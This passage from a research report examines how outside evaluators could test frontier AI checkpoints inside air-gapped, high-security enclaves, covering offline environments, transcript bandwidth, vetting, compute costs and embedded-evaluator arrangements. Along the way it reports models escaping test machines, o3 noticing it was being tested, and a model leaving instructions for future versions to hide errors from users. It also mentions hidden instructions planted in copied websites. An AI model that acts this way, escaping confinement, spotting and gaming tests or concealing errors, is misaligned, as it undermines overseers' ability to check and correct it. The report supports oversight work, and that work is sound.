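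Interpretability is harder to accommodate. The draft requires the enclave's chips to run only signed operations, and the developer must also stop anyone from combining permitted operations to leak data. The chips could accept operations only in approved sequences. That works when a model is answering questions, because the sequence hardly changes, but interpretability researchers keep inventing new ways to read or alter the numbers inside a model. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such restrictions are feasible for interpretability and other work on the weights.

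Hurel and colleagues rated the security risks of different types of access and arrived at a similar ordering. They considered permission to change a model's internals the most dangerous and querying among the least. The ratings are indicative judgements, and the two orderings are not wholly independent because Omer Nevo of Irregular contributed to both projects. Their agreement still suggests that developers will offer queries more readily than fine-tuning.

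A developer that refuses fine-tuning for security reasons needs a larger safety margin, so it should agree to act on weaker signs of danger. If the refusal doubled the elicitation gap from 3 to 6, the margin for the day-45 checkpoint in the earlier example would also double, from about 8.7 to about 17.

### Offline websites, software and networks

An agent test gives the model a computer, some tools and something to act on. Before a test behind an air gap begins, the team has to supply everything the model might look for.

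Software packages are probably the most tedious part. Programmers, and models that write programs, install packages of other people's code from public libraries as they work, and one package may depend on dozens more. The team could copy a whole library and screen an enormous amount of code, or copy only the packages it expects the model to need. If a needed package is missing, the model may fail a task and the team may mistake that for a lack of ability. The team can reduce this risk by first having a released model do the same tasks outside the boundary and copying everything it downloads. A stronger checkpoint may still try packages that the released model didn't use, so the team should count failures caused by missing software separately.

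Copied websites have the same problem and can also contain hidden instructions aimed at any model that reads them. Hurel and colleagues rated this a medium risk for tests that involve tools. They rated a backdoor in a tool a high risk, because an attacker could use it to keep access after the test ended.

Target networks are easier to bring in because testers already simulate them. A team could pack a cyber range such as UK AISI's "The Last Ones" into files that recreate each computer. But a virus scanner would probably flag these files, because they contain deliberately flawed software and perhaps attack programs for the model to use. A human reviewer would have to approve them for use on the confined machines only.

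The breaches of 2026 are a good reason for this effort. Anthropic, Meta and Google all had incidents that began in misconfigured test environments, and the outside testing firm Irregular was also involved. UK AISI has deliberately run tests with live internet access, and unclear limits may have contributed to a breach in one of them. Safety in all these environments depended on someone setting up or explaining the limits correctly. If the machines had had no physical link to the outside, the same mistakes could not have affected other people's computers.

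Even behind an air gap, a model that escapes its test machine can attack the company's own research network, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Hacking tests therefore need their own machines inside the boundary, connected to the rest of the SL5 Network only by the link that carries prompts to the enclave and answers back.

The team also loses some realism. A frozen copy of the web lacks recent news and newly published software flaws, and it has no people to persuade or working services to sign up for. Capability evaluations that depend on any of these will tend to understate what the model could do outside the boundary. Tests that involve attacking a simulated network lose less realism because UK AISI's ranges were already artificial.

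In a propensity evaluation, the main worry is that the model will notice it is being tested. If the test uses an offline copy of the web, sites outside the copy fail to load and no page is newer than the day the team made it. Later checkpoints may be especially quick to pick up such clues, as o3's were. But if the model has done all its reinforcement learning behind the same air gap with a similar copy, an offline test would look much like ordinary training, and a live website might be a stronger sign of a test. The result would then be better evidence of how the model behaves in training, but the team would still know little about how it behaves with a live connection.

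Some tests need incomplete copies. Inside a sealed network, testers could recreate the failed search that preceded the 20 September escape and let the model keep trying for hours. Doing this on a connected machine would be reckless.

Evaluators cannot run live-internet tests on a checkpoint while it remains behind the air gap. Someone would first have to move the weights to a connected machine, which would expose them to the theft the enclave is meant to prevent. These tests would have to wait until the developer was willing to move the model to less protected servers, probably shortly before its release.

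### Getting the transcripts to the evaluator's desk

The model's answers have to travel from the enclave to the team's desk on the wider network, within the physical limit on how fast data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet chosen a figure for that limit. Suppose the developer wants a one-terabyte model to take a year to leak:

1,000 GB ÷ 365 days ≈ 2.7 GB a day

The team's agent tests could use this up quickly. Suppose it makes 10,000 attempts, and each produces a transcript of a million tokens at four bytes per token:

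10,000 × 1,000,000 × 4 bytes = 40 GB

40 GB ÷ 2.7 GB a day ≈ 15 days

For those 15 days, the team would be using the enclave's whole allowance, with nothing left for the company's own researchers.

At 100 bytes per attempt, the scores for 10,000 attempts would take up only one megabyte. The limit therefore hardly affects a capability evaluation in which a program can check whether the attack succeeded. It restricts a propensity evaluation much more, because someone has to examine what the model wrote.

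The allowance might also have to be smaller, because a copy of the weights stored less precisely, at a quarter of the size, may work nearly as well. If a thief needed only 250 GB, the developer would have to cut the limit to about 0.7 GB a day, and the transcripts would take 58 days. The team could save some time by compressing its files. Text often shrinks to a third or a quarter of its size, which would cut the original 15 days to four or five. Security staff would then have to unpack the files to check for hidden data, since the draft also recommends monitoring for messages hidden inside ordinary ones.

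To save bandwidth, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. This is sensible for employees who only want finished code, but it would deprive evaluators of some of their most useful evidence, including the kind that revealed o3's awareness of tests. Apollo Research needs the raw text for its assessments for similar reasons.

Transcripts that exceed the limit could leave on an encrypted drive. The draft allows such drives for large transfers, although it mainly discusses using them to move data between enclaves. A drive large enough for the transcripts might also hold a large part of the weights, so staff would have to check its contents. The developer would also lose the protection of a link too slow for stealing the weights.

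A better solution is to do most of the reading inside the enclave. The draft permits systems that handle large amounts of data to run there, so the data never crosses the slow link. The team could not read everything itself. At 250 words (about 330 tokens) a minute, one person would need about six working days to read a million-token transcript, so five people could read about eight of the 10,000 transcripts in two weeks.

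The team therefore needs software, probably including another language model, to search the transcripts for suspicious passages. Once the developer had signed the search program, evaluators could send it new queries without writing new code. Five hundred passages of 2,000 tokens each would total only 4 MB, so the bandwidth limit would hardly matter, and the result would depend on how good the search was. A search can miss unfamiliar wording, such as o3's "watchers", so the team should also read some transcripts picked at random. A hundred complete transcripts would use about a seventh of a day's allowance.

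Interpretability data would be too large to export in bulk. If a model has 100 layers, and each produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, every token generates 2 MB of data. A day's export allowance would then cover fewer than 1,400 tokens, or about two pages of text. Researchers would have to analyze the data inside the enclave and send out only the results.

### Who may sit at the desk

Any desk connected to the SL5 Network must be in a Red Zone, the draft's term for an area where people can handle protected information. Red Zones follow US government standards for SCIFs, the secure rooms where officials handle sensitive intelligence. Everyone enters through a pair of interlocking doors that prevent one person from slipping in behind another. The draft bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video calls. An evaluator whose scaffold breaks cannot phone the colleague who wrote it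 or search the web for the error message, so for each tool, the team should include someone who can repair it.

The developer gives every position in the company one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 to SenL-5. At all levels, people fill in a detailed disclosure form modelled on the US government's own. The requirements then build up:

| Level | Main additions |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring |
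| SenL-3 | Reports of foreign contacts; limits on other employment |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the person and their referees; notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Special rules for custodians of the weights; restrictions on later jobs |

These rules are designed for employees. Evaluators from METR or Apollo Research work for another organisation, which may also test rival companies' models. From SenL-3 upwards, they would probably need an exception to the limits on other employment. At SenL-5, the restrictions on later jobs might stop them from testing a competitor's model the following year.

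Most evaluators would therefore enter as escorted visitors. Anyone without SenL-5, including staff at SenL-4, must have a SenL-5 holder with them continuously in a Red Zone, and the company logs everything they do. Two authorised people must also be present at all times. If a team shared one room for ten eight-hour days, two escorts would spend a total of 160 hours there. The same small group has to authorise operations on the weights, so escorting evaluators would leave it less time for the training run.

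Evaluators with an escort may be allowed into the room but not to use the system. The draft builds on a US government control that requires screening before anyone gets system access, but it does not specify what level of screening an outsider would need to send prompts to a protected model. An employee could type for the evaluators, but this would slow their follow-up to unexpected answers.

Visitors can also remember what they see and hear. In its work on protecting algorithmic secrets, RAND warns that knowledge of how a company builds its models can leak through conversations and visible screens. But evaluators elicit more from a model when they can ask its engineers which tools it was trained with and how it usually fails. The company could give evaluators a separate room, away from other people's screens, and write down the answers they need in advance, though neither measure would fully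 replace a conversation with the engineers.

Developers have some reason to worry about giving outsiders access. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* describes how a large model from the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024, reportedly after Mistral shared it with a few other companies and an employee of one of them passed it on. Hurel and colleagues recount a similar leak in 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the weights appeared on a public file-sharing network. In both cases, outsiders had received their own copy of the model. Evaluators would never receive one under the SL5 draft, so these leaks are a reason to bring evaluators to the model rather than exclude them.

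The draft does not say how long a person's first vetting takes. It gives only the interval between repeat checks, which is 18 months at SenL-1 and 13 months at SenL-5. US government clearances can take many months, and a federal progress report, *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR*, lists getting people to work faster as one of the four goals of the current reforms. Private checks may be quicker because companies can consult fewer records, but for the same reason Thiergart and colleagues doubt that these checks are enough against the most capable states. Developers can grant provisional access with extra safeguards while vetting continues. It would be safer to vet a list of evaluators before the training run starts, so that the wait does not use up testing time.

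Companies cannot simply use the government's security clearance system. According to RAND, applicants for a US clearance need a federal agency to sponsor them and official duties that require classified information. An evaluator from a non-profit would often have neither. A clearance also would not settle which information an evaluator may see. The Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* notes that a clearance holder must still have a demonstrated need to know the particular information.

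Foreign evaluators face more uncertainty. US clearances go only to citizens, with narrow exceptions. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how the private SenL system would screen non-US citizens and staff in offices abroad to an equivalent standard. UK AISI's staff may already hold British clearances, but the draft has no rule for recognising them. A developer that admitted only Americans would shut out much of UK AISI, which compared two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, and probably many of Apollo Research's staff.

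Hurel and colleagues recommend several controls for evaluators: access that expires automatically, logs of each session, rules for destroying data, and a duty to tell the developer about dangerous abilities within a fixed number of hours. But they wrote for independent evaluators in general and left out government regulators, so their list does not cover escorts, signed scaffolds or a share of the enclave's bandwidth.

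Developers could find the remaining gaps by rehearsing. *Guy*, a profile of an SL5 team member on the website of MATS, an AI safety research programme, reports that the team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers. Evaluators could take a test set and a scaffold through one of these, using a publicly available model in place of the secret checkpoint, and record how many days screening and signing take.

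## How much computing power would the tests need?

Once the evaluators and their tools are inside the isolation boundary, they need accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, to test the checkpoint. A round of tests uses very few accelerators compared with the training run. The harder problem is making sure enough are free inside the boundary when a checkpoint is ready.

### The cost of one round

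For each token it processes, a model does roughly two arithmetic operations (a multiplication and an addition) per active parameter. Parameters are another name for weights, and the active ones are those the model uses for a given token, since many large models use only part of themselves at a time. The cost of a round is therefore:

operations = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × 2 × active parameters

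Suppose the evaluators set 300 tasks and allow eight attempts at each, with 2 million tokens per attempt, and the model has 200 billion active parameters:

300 × 8 × 2 million × 2 × 200 billion ≈ 1.9 × 10²¹ operations

If the whole training run takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the tests add about 0.0004%.

An Nvidia H100 accelerator is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the tests reach only 5% of that speed, the round takes about 10,700 accelerator-hours, or 64 accelerators for a week. The assumed speed is low because a model generates text one token at a time and the chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. Training uses the chips much more efficiently, and at 40% of their rated speed, a 90-day run of this size would need about 160,000 accelerators.

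These are all assumptions, and changing one at a time gives very different answers:

| Change to the example | Accelerator-hours | Accelerators for a week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,700 | 64 |
| 1 trillion active parameters | 53,000 | 320 |
| 100 million tokens per attempt | 530,000 | 3,200 |
| 20% of rated speed | 2,700 | 16 |
| Only 6% of tokens need new computation | 640 | 4 |

The token count in the last row includes the same text many times, because after each command the agent's scaffold sends the model the whole conversation again with the result added. A server can cache its earlier work on that text. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) examined 693 agent runs and found that, with caching, only 6% of the tokens needed new computation. The saving in time would be smaller, because generating new text is the slow part.

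The smallest figures in the table are also too small to be practical, because the whole model has to fit in memory. A checkpoint with a trillion weights takes up 2 TB, and an H100 typically has 80 GB of memory. With eight accelerators to a server, one copy needs four servers, or 32 accelerators, even if the evaluators ask only a few questions.

### Fine-tuning and grading

Training takes about three times as many operations per token as running the model, so fine-tuning the checkpoint on 100 million tokens of examples would take 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or 6% of the example round. Fine-tuning also needs more memory than running the model, mainly for the optimiser. At a total of 16 bytes per weight, a trillion weights would need about 200 accelerators, though some methods avoid most of the extra memory by training only a small set of added weights. Evaluators then have to test the fine-tuned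 copy as well as the original, which doubles the round and adds more computation than the fine-tuning itself.

Some tests need many copies of a model. The reward-seeking study of o3 fine-tuned 36 models from each checkpoint. At 100 million tokens per copy, the fine-tuning alone would take more than twice as much computing power as the example round.

To preview the finished model, the developer would train a copy of a halfway checkpoint at a falling learning rate. This would take about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, the same as 13,000 example rounds. No reserve for outside evaluators would be that large, so the developer would have to plan the preview as part of the training run.

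Grading takes almost no computing power when a program can check the answer. Otherwise, another model has to read the answer and grade it. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), which tested coding agents on neuroscience data, used two models to grade every experiment. A grader can read each conversation once, without the repeats, so even two graders as large as the checkpoint should add only about 12% to the operations. They would also take up memory on the enclave's accelerators.

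### How the example compares with published budgets

The example's 2 million tokens per attempt is close to the 2.5 million that AISI allows in its main set of hacking tasks. Both amounts are now too small for the hardest tests. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI study by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), used limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens. On 71 hacking tasks, with five attempts each and a limit of 50 million, one model could use up to 17.8 billion tokens, compared with 4.8 billion in the whole example. The study tested ten models, and all were still improving at the limit. Extra tokens helped much less on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, where going from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 percentage points.

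Ten runs of AISI's "The Last Ones", at up to 100 million tokens each, could use a billion tokens on one task. That is about a fifth of the example's total for 300 tasks. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) also gave agents 100 million tokens per task, on programming and machine learning problems, so budgets of this size are no longer unusual.

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put the rental price of an H100 at $2.82 an hour in March 2026. At that price, the example round would cost about $30,000, or $12.50 per attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported an average cost of about $10 per attempt, and a maximum below $60, with a limit of 50 million tokens. The example therefore probably overestimates the hardware needed per token, mainly because it ignores the cache. But AISI's models may have been smaller, and many of its attempts will have ended well before the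 limit.

AISI also found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Evaluators could sensibly keep the low limit for most tasks and raise it for the hardest. If they allowed 100 million tokens on 20 of the 300 tasks, the round would need about 270 accelerators for a week. Testing a fine-tuned copy as well would double this to 540, and allowing as much again for graders and repeated runs would bring the total to about 1,100, which is still less than 1% of the training cluster.

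The allowance for repeated runs is not excessive. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes an evaluation with six runs per task and about 1,000 runs in all. In theory the runs take about a day, but the full process usually takes at least one to two weeks because the software that runs the tasks breaks, some tasks need repairs, and people have to check whether the model cheated. For unreleased models, METR also has to set up access controls and deal with unfamiliar interfaces.

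In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom spent more on each attempt. Their benchmark for the research group Epoch AI consists of 68 mathematical conjectures that were unsolved in August 2026. A model gets one attempt at each, with a limit of 72 hours and $300, which is 24 times what the example allows per attempt. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures in a full run that cost roughly $20,000. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, raised the number solved to five and the total cost to more than $220,000. If evaluators spent $300 on each of the 2,400 attempts, the round would cost $720,000, still little compared with the cost of the training run. The benchmark would also suit an air gap, because the model already works without a network connection, using an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers.

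Testing later models will take more tokens, because evaluators will have to set them longer tasks. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task. AISI cautions that tasks vary a lot around this trend, which it has tested only in hacking and software engineering. At a billion tokens per attempt, ten attempts at one week-long task would use twice as many tokens as the whole example.

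Researchers disagree about how fast the cost will grow. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that models had grown about 4,000-fold over seven years and the tokens they generate per task about 100,000-fold, so the cost of peak performance may have been rising exponentially. An analysis of METR's data published by Redwood Research found that longer tasks did not cost more relative to what a person would charge, at least among tasks that models completed. Capping spending at 1/32 of the human cost, or $125 for a week of work worth $4,000, hardly slowed the trend. Both accounts are compatible with AISI's steep rise in tokens, since much of that rise is probably cheap rereading from the cache. Evaluators who want to know what a well-funded attacker could do should still spend more than the typical successful attempt needed.

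### Why more accelerators may not bring faster results

The evaluators can run all 2,400 attempts at the same time, but the commands within an attempt must run in order because each depends on the result of the one before. In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, agents typically used 12 to 25 million tokens in about an hour. At that pace, an attempt takes four to eight hours with 100 million tokens and two to three days with a billion, however many accelerators are free. Adamczewski and Bloom's longest successful attempt took 84 hours.

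Splitting a long attempt into several short ones helps on some tasks. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones using the same total number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that models answered without tools, the success rate rose from 42% to 61%. It hardly changed on difficult mathematics problems, and three of the newest models did slightly worse. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) found that research agents can also do better with several shorter sessions, since a long history can make an agent give up too early. But no model that AISI tested finished "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens, so evaluators who split 100 million tokens into ten attempts would have recorded no complete attacks.

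Testers can also save time by stopping attempts that look hopeless. *EarlyEval* (2026) trained software to predict the outcome of an attempt from its early steps, which saved many tokens on coding benchmarks while largely preserving the models' scores. Stopping early is riskier in a test for dangerous abilities, where a late and unexpected success may be the most important result.

Evaluators will also find it hard to book exactly the time they need. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that human difficulty ratings only weakly predicted how many tokens an agent used on 500 coding tasks. About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Evaluators can use AISI's trend to tell an hour-long task from a week-long one, but not to set an exact timetable.

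Before testing a checkpoint, engineers have to get it running. Training software splits the weights across many machines and may save them with the optimiser's numbers. To serve the model (make it available to answer questions), engineers extract the weights, often store them at lower precision, and divide them among a much smaller group of accelerators. They then have to confirm that the converted model gives nearly the same answers as the original, because a conversion error could look like a lack of ability. This is mostly a problem in pre-training, because during reinforcement learning the developer already serves the latest weights to generate the model's attempts at its training tasks.

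*Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes a data centre whose engineers tested every pre-training checkpoint. The evaluation jobs waited in the queue longer than any other kind of job, and loading the model from remote storage was another bottleneck. The engineers proposed loading the model into each machine's memory once for several tests, and moving the scoring to ordinary processors so that the accelerators did not sit idle. Since the company's own tests waited longest, an outsider's tests would probably wait too, unless the developer had promised capacity for them.

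### Reserved, borrowed or paused accelerators

A developer training behind an air gap can't rent more accelerators if it runs short, so it has to install spares in the Weight Enclave before it needs them, preferably before the run starts. Renting may be difficult even on an ordinary network. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares trying to rent a cluster to trying to buy drugs.

The developer can reserve accelerators for the tests, borrow them from the training run, or pause the run. The costs below assume the larger round of 1,100 accelerators for a week and a price of $2.82 an hour:

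| Arrangement | Approximate cost | Delay to training |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | $6.7 million for 90 days | None |
| Borrowed | $0.5 million per round | About an hour, plus any restarts |
| Paused | $76 million per week | The length of the pause |

A reserve of accelerators lets evaluators begin as soon as the checkpoint is ready. Between rounds, the developer can use the reserve for its own tests or to replace accelerators that fail, provided it returns them before the next round. The main risk is that the developer installs too few.

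Borrowing accelerators from a pre-training run may take more computing time than it appears to, because they work in step with one another. To release 1,100 of them, engineers may have to stop the run, restart it on fewer machines and later reverse the change, which could easily take longer than the hour of lost computing. Borrowing works better in reinforcement learning, because many of the accelerators are already running the model and engineers can give some of them test tasks instead.

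A pause leaves about 160,000 accelerators idle, at a cost of roughly $10.8 million a day. Rental prices vary too much for a precise figure. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median of $1.60 an hour in November 2026 for a group of older chips that includes the H100. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated this October, lists $5.97 for capacity booked in advance from Amazon. At these prices, the daily cost would be between $6 million and $23 million. The loss would be smaller if the developer gave the accelerators other work.

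Pausing does little to speed up the tests. In theory, the whole cluster could do the example round in four minutes, but the longest attempts would still take hours or days. The developer would be paying to keep the model from improving during the tests. For the day-45 checkpoint in the earlier example, a 20-day pause would reduce the safety margin from about 8.7 to 6 and cost about $217 million. Testing each time compute grows by a fifth would reduce the margin to about 5.2 while training continued. Early in the run, these tests would come about two days apart, so three week-long rounds would overlap and the reserve would have to be three times as large. The larger reserve would be 3,300 accelerators, or about 2% of the cluster, and would cost roughly $20 million over 90 days.

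If the evaluators have enough staff to keep up with so many rounds, a larger reserve is a much better use of computing power than routine pauses. A pause makes more sense when a quick test has found something alarming and the developer needs a few days to learn how serious it is.

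## How could outsiders run the tests, and could their results be trusted?

Once accelerators are available inside the isolation boundary, the developer and the evaluators still have to agree on who questions the model and who reads its answers. The developer could run the evaluators' tests itself and give them the transcripts. It could let evaluators question the checkpoint in person, host them on site for the whole run, or invite government staff. It could also store the checkpoints and have someone test them after the run. A developer can combine these arrangements, and its choice affects how much outsiders should trust the results.

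| Arrangement | What the evaluator learns | What the developer risks | Fit with an air gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer runs a fixed test set | Scores and transcripts, with no quick follow-up | Harm from an outsider's code | Very good: only files cross the boundary |
| Evaluator queries checkpoints from a terminal inside | Answers to new questions as they come up | Leaks of transcripts and of anything the visitor sees | Good, once the people and tools are inside |
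| Evaluators stay for the length of the run | Training data, decisions and staff opinions as well | Leaks of research secrets | Fair: they need lasting clearance and desks |
| Cleared government staff test on the isolated network | The same as a visitor, plus answers to secret questions | The state learns its secrets and may want the model | Good for people, poor for classified questions |
| Someone tests stored checkpoints after the run | How the model changed during training | Theft of files that it keeps for longer | Very good, but the results cannot change the run |

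### Tests during and after the run

In what Apollo Research calls a client-run test, evaluators send the developer a fixed set of tests, and the developer runs them on its own checkpoints and returns the transcripts. Apollo wants developers to start trying this now. It suits an air gap because no evaluators need to be vetted or escorted. The developer has to run outsiders' code, which could hide an attack, so Apollo proposes scanning the code with coding agents before running it in a strong sandbox.

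The main drawback is that evaluators cannot follow up quickly. Suppose a transcript contains a puzzling remark about "watchers", like those in o3's reasoning. An evaluator at a terminal could change the scenario and see within minutes whether the remark disappears. If the developer runs the tests, the evaluator has to write a new one, send it through screening and wait for the next batch. Evaluators could send a program that chooses each question based on earlier answers, but it would only test possibilities that someone had foreseen.

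Apollo therefore considers tests that evaluators run themselves "strictly more useful". It proposes that they reach the checkpoint remotely through an interface, but with an air gap they would have to use a terminal inside the boundary. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, presumably over ordinary connections. It also told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveys AI companies about safety, that assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the candidates for launch. OpenAI didn't specify the stage of training in either statement, so "early" may mean little more than "before the final version".

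Testing stored checkpoints after the run gives evaluators time to repeat experiments and compare many points in training, as Apollo and OpenAI did with o3. A hundred checkpoints of 2 TB each would take 200 TB, which is not much for a large data centre. Apollo also suggests practising on older runs, because a leak about an outdated model would do less harm. However, the developer has to guard the files for longer, and the results can influence only the release and the next run.

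### Training data and the developer's decisions

Apollo's full scheme for a training-run assessment has three parts, and developers could introduce them gradually:

- In a checkpoint evaluation, evaluators only question the model. They need its raw reasoning, but no training data or details of the algorithms.
- In a data inspection, they examine what went into training. Apollo lists the material from least to most sensitive: the fine-tuning examples, then the reinforcement-learning tasks and graders, then the records of the model's attempts.
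- In a process review, they read a log of what engineers noticed during the run and what they did about it, such as adding data, repairing a task or returning to an earlier checkpoint.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports, citing TechCrunch, that during training GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users. A checkpoint evaluation would reveal this only if one of its scenarios gave the model a reason to leave such instructions. In a data inspection, evaluators could search the training records for the instructions and find out whether the graders had rewarded them.

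Data inspections can also help explain why a behaviour appeared. A faulty set of examples is fairly easy to remove, but a pressure spread across hundreds of tasks is much harder to deal with. Apollo worries that company teams will have an incentive to conclude that the problem was easy to fix. Process reviews would also show how often engineers patched the model after seeing something alarming, although Apollo admits that nobody yet knows how much patching is too much.

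The developer could keep the training data to itself and let evaluators write instructions for a model that searches it. The evaluators would get back only scores, perhaps with the highest-scoring examples and those on which several grading models disagreed. This would work well behind an air gap because the results are small. But evaluators probably need to see some raw data to write good instructions, as Apollo acknowledges.

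### Which secrets the boundary can protect

Apollo uses the term "diffuse" for secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data. A developer can protect them by keeping all the analysis on its own machines and limiting how fast data leaves. "Concentrated" secrets, such as a trick in the training algorithm or the source of a good set of tasks, fit into a few sentences. An evaluator can remember these, so limiting the output doesn't protect them. The usual protection is a confidentiality agreement.

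The model's written reasoning is also a bulk secret, because a competitor could train its own model on it. A limit that protects the weights may still let out too much reasoning. At four bytes per token, the earlier example of 2.7 GB a day would let out about 675 million tokens, and a competitor could probably learn a lot from a few days of that. This is another reason for evaluators to read most transcripts inside the enclave and take out only excerpts.

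Apollo expects process reviews to be much easier to arrange than data inspections, because the developer can remove sensitive details from the log. This may be optimistic. If an engineer writes that doubling one type of task made the model far better at programming, a competitor could use that line. If the developer removes the type of task from the log, evaluators may be unable to tell whether the change also affected the model's honesty.

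Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels for the EU's Code of Practice, which overlap with much of the above. Even the lowest level includes checkpoints, helpful-only versions, raw reasoning and the ability to turn off safety filters, so they treat testing a checkpoint as basic access. They think companies could already offer the second level, which includes fine-tuning and token probabilities. They recommend giving testers at least 20 business days for these two levels and longer for the third.

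Token probabilities would be especially useful where computing power and bandwidth are limited. If a model gives a dishonest one-word answer 1% of the time, evaluators would have to ask about 300 times for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With token probabilities, they could see the 1% after asking once. But Charnock and colleagues warn that these probabilities can also reveal details of the model's design.

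Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access. They rated it high-risk for tampering, bypassing safety controls, misuse of the model in real attacks, and access that continues after the evaluation should have ended. They rated permission to read the internals high-risk for theft and accidental exposure, and querying high-risk only for bypassing safety controls.

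A developer could remove much of the risk of tampering by letting evaluators change only a separate copy of the model and deleting it afterwards, while training continues from the original. The copy would still be dangerous in the wrong hands, particularly after fine-tuning to remove its refusals, but evaluators could not take it out of a working enclave.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The closest early precedent for placing evaluators inside a company is the three weeks a METR staff member spent at Anthropic examining monitoring and security systems. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic gave him substantial access to internal systems and information, and that its staff answered his questions throughout. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an Anthropic employee initiated the project. The project is a precedent for giving an outsider internal access, but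 not for having one test checkpoints.

In September 2026, Amodei proposed a much larger role for outside evaluators and committed Anthropic to it immediately. Under the pledge, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), evaluators embedded in the company would have "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how models were trained. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would do the same.

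Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reported that the team has six people and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team does not get user data, legal material or information about the models' design. Anthropic can't forbid publication, but it can ask METR to remove information in certain agreed categories.

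OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations. The terms vary considerably:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They can query intermediate checkpoints and see training data and records of what engineers changed.
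- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, using checkpoints, training transcripts and monitoring records.
- Transluce, a non-profit research group, has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, will analyse the internal computations of models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the main audience for its work is OpenAI's own researchers.

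METR's project comes closest to the outside checkpoint testing discussed here. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let METR set its own priorities and develop its own experiments within the chosen run. It is unclear from those terms whether the run will still be in progress when METR studies it. Goodfire's work is also new. In January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried full access to a closed model's internals.

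Critics welcomed the projects but said they fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

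Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may withhold material for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to do so just because a finding is unfavourable. This protects Apollo, though an outsider will find it hard to tell whether a stated security reason is genuine.

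All this is useful practice for working behind an air gap. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists a secure on-site environment among its protocols, and the company's training clusters are already cut off from the internet. If assessors cannot work under those conditions, they would probably do worse under the SL5 draft. Over a four-month stay, two escorts would spend a total of roughly 1,400 hours in the evaluators' room, so the developer would do better to clear long-term evaluators fully. But cleared evaluators who work beside the engineers for months may find it harder to remain critical of them.

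### Government staff and classified questions

Government testers may already hold clearances, and they can ask questions that private evaluators are not allowed to see. For example, testing whether a model helps with nuclear weapons may require comparing its answers with classified facts. A private evaluator cannot always tell whether a plausible answer is right.

Finding a place to ask the question is difficult. An SL5 Network would follow many government standards, but a company would still own it, and officials could not put classified material on it without formal approval. The company could instead send a copy of the checkpoint to a government network, but that would take the weights out of the enclave and give thieves a second place to attack. The government would also need enough accelerators to run the model.

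The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has worked with Anthropic since 2024 to test whether Claude reveals dangerous nuclear information. Some of this testing reportedly took place in a top-secret environment. This testing is a precedent for officials testing a commercial model on a classified system, but public accounts do not describe tests of checkpoints from a training run in progress, which would be much more sensitive.

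A compromise would be to keep the checkpoint in the company's enclave and ask it unclassified questions there. Cleared officials could then take the answers to a government system and compare them with the secret facts. This would not work for every test, because the questions might reveal what the officials know.

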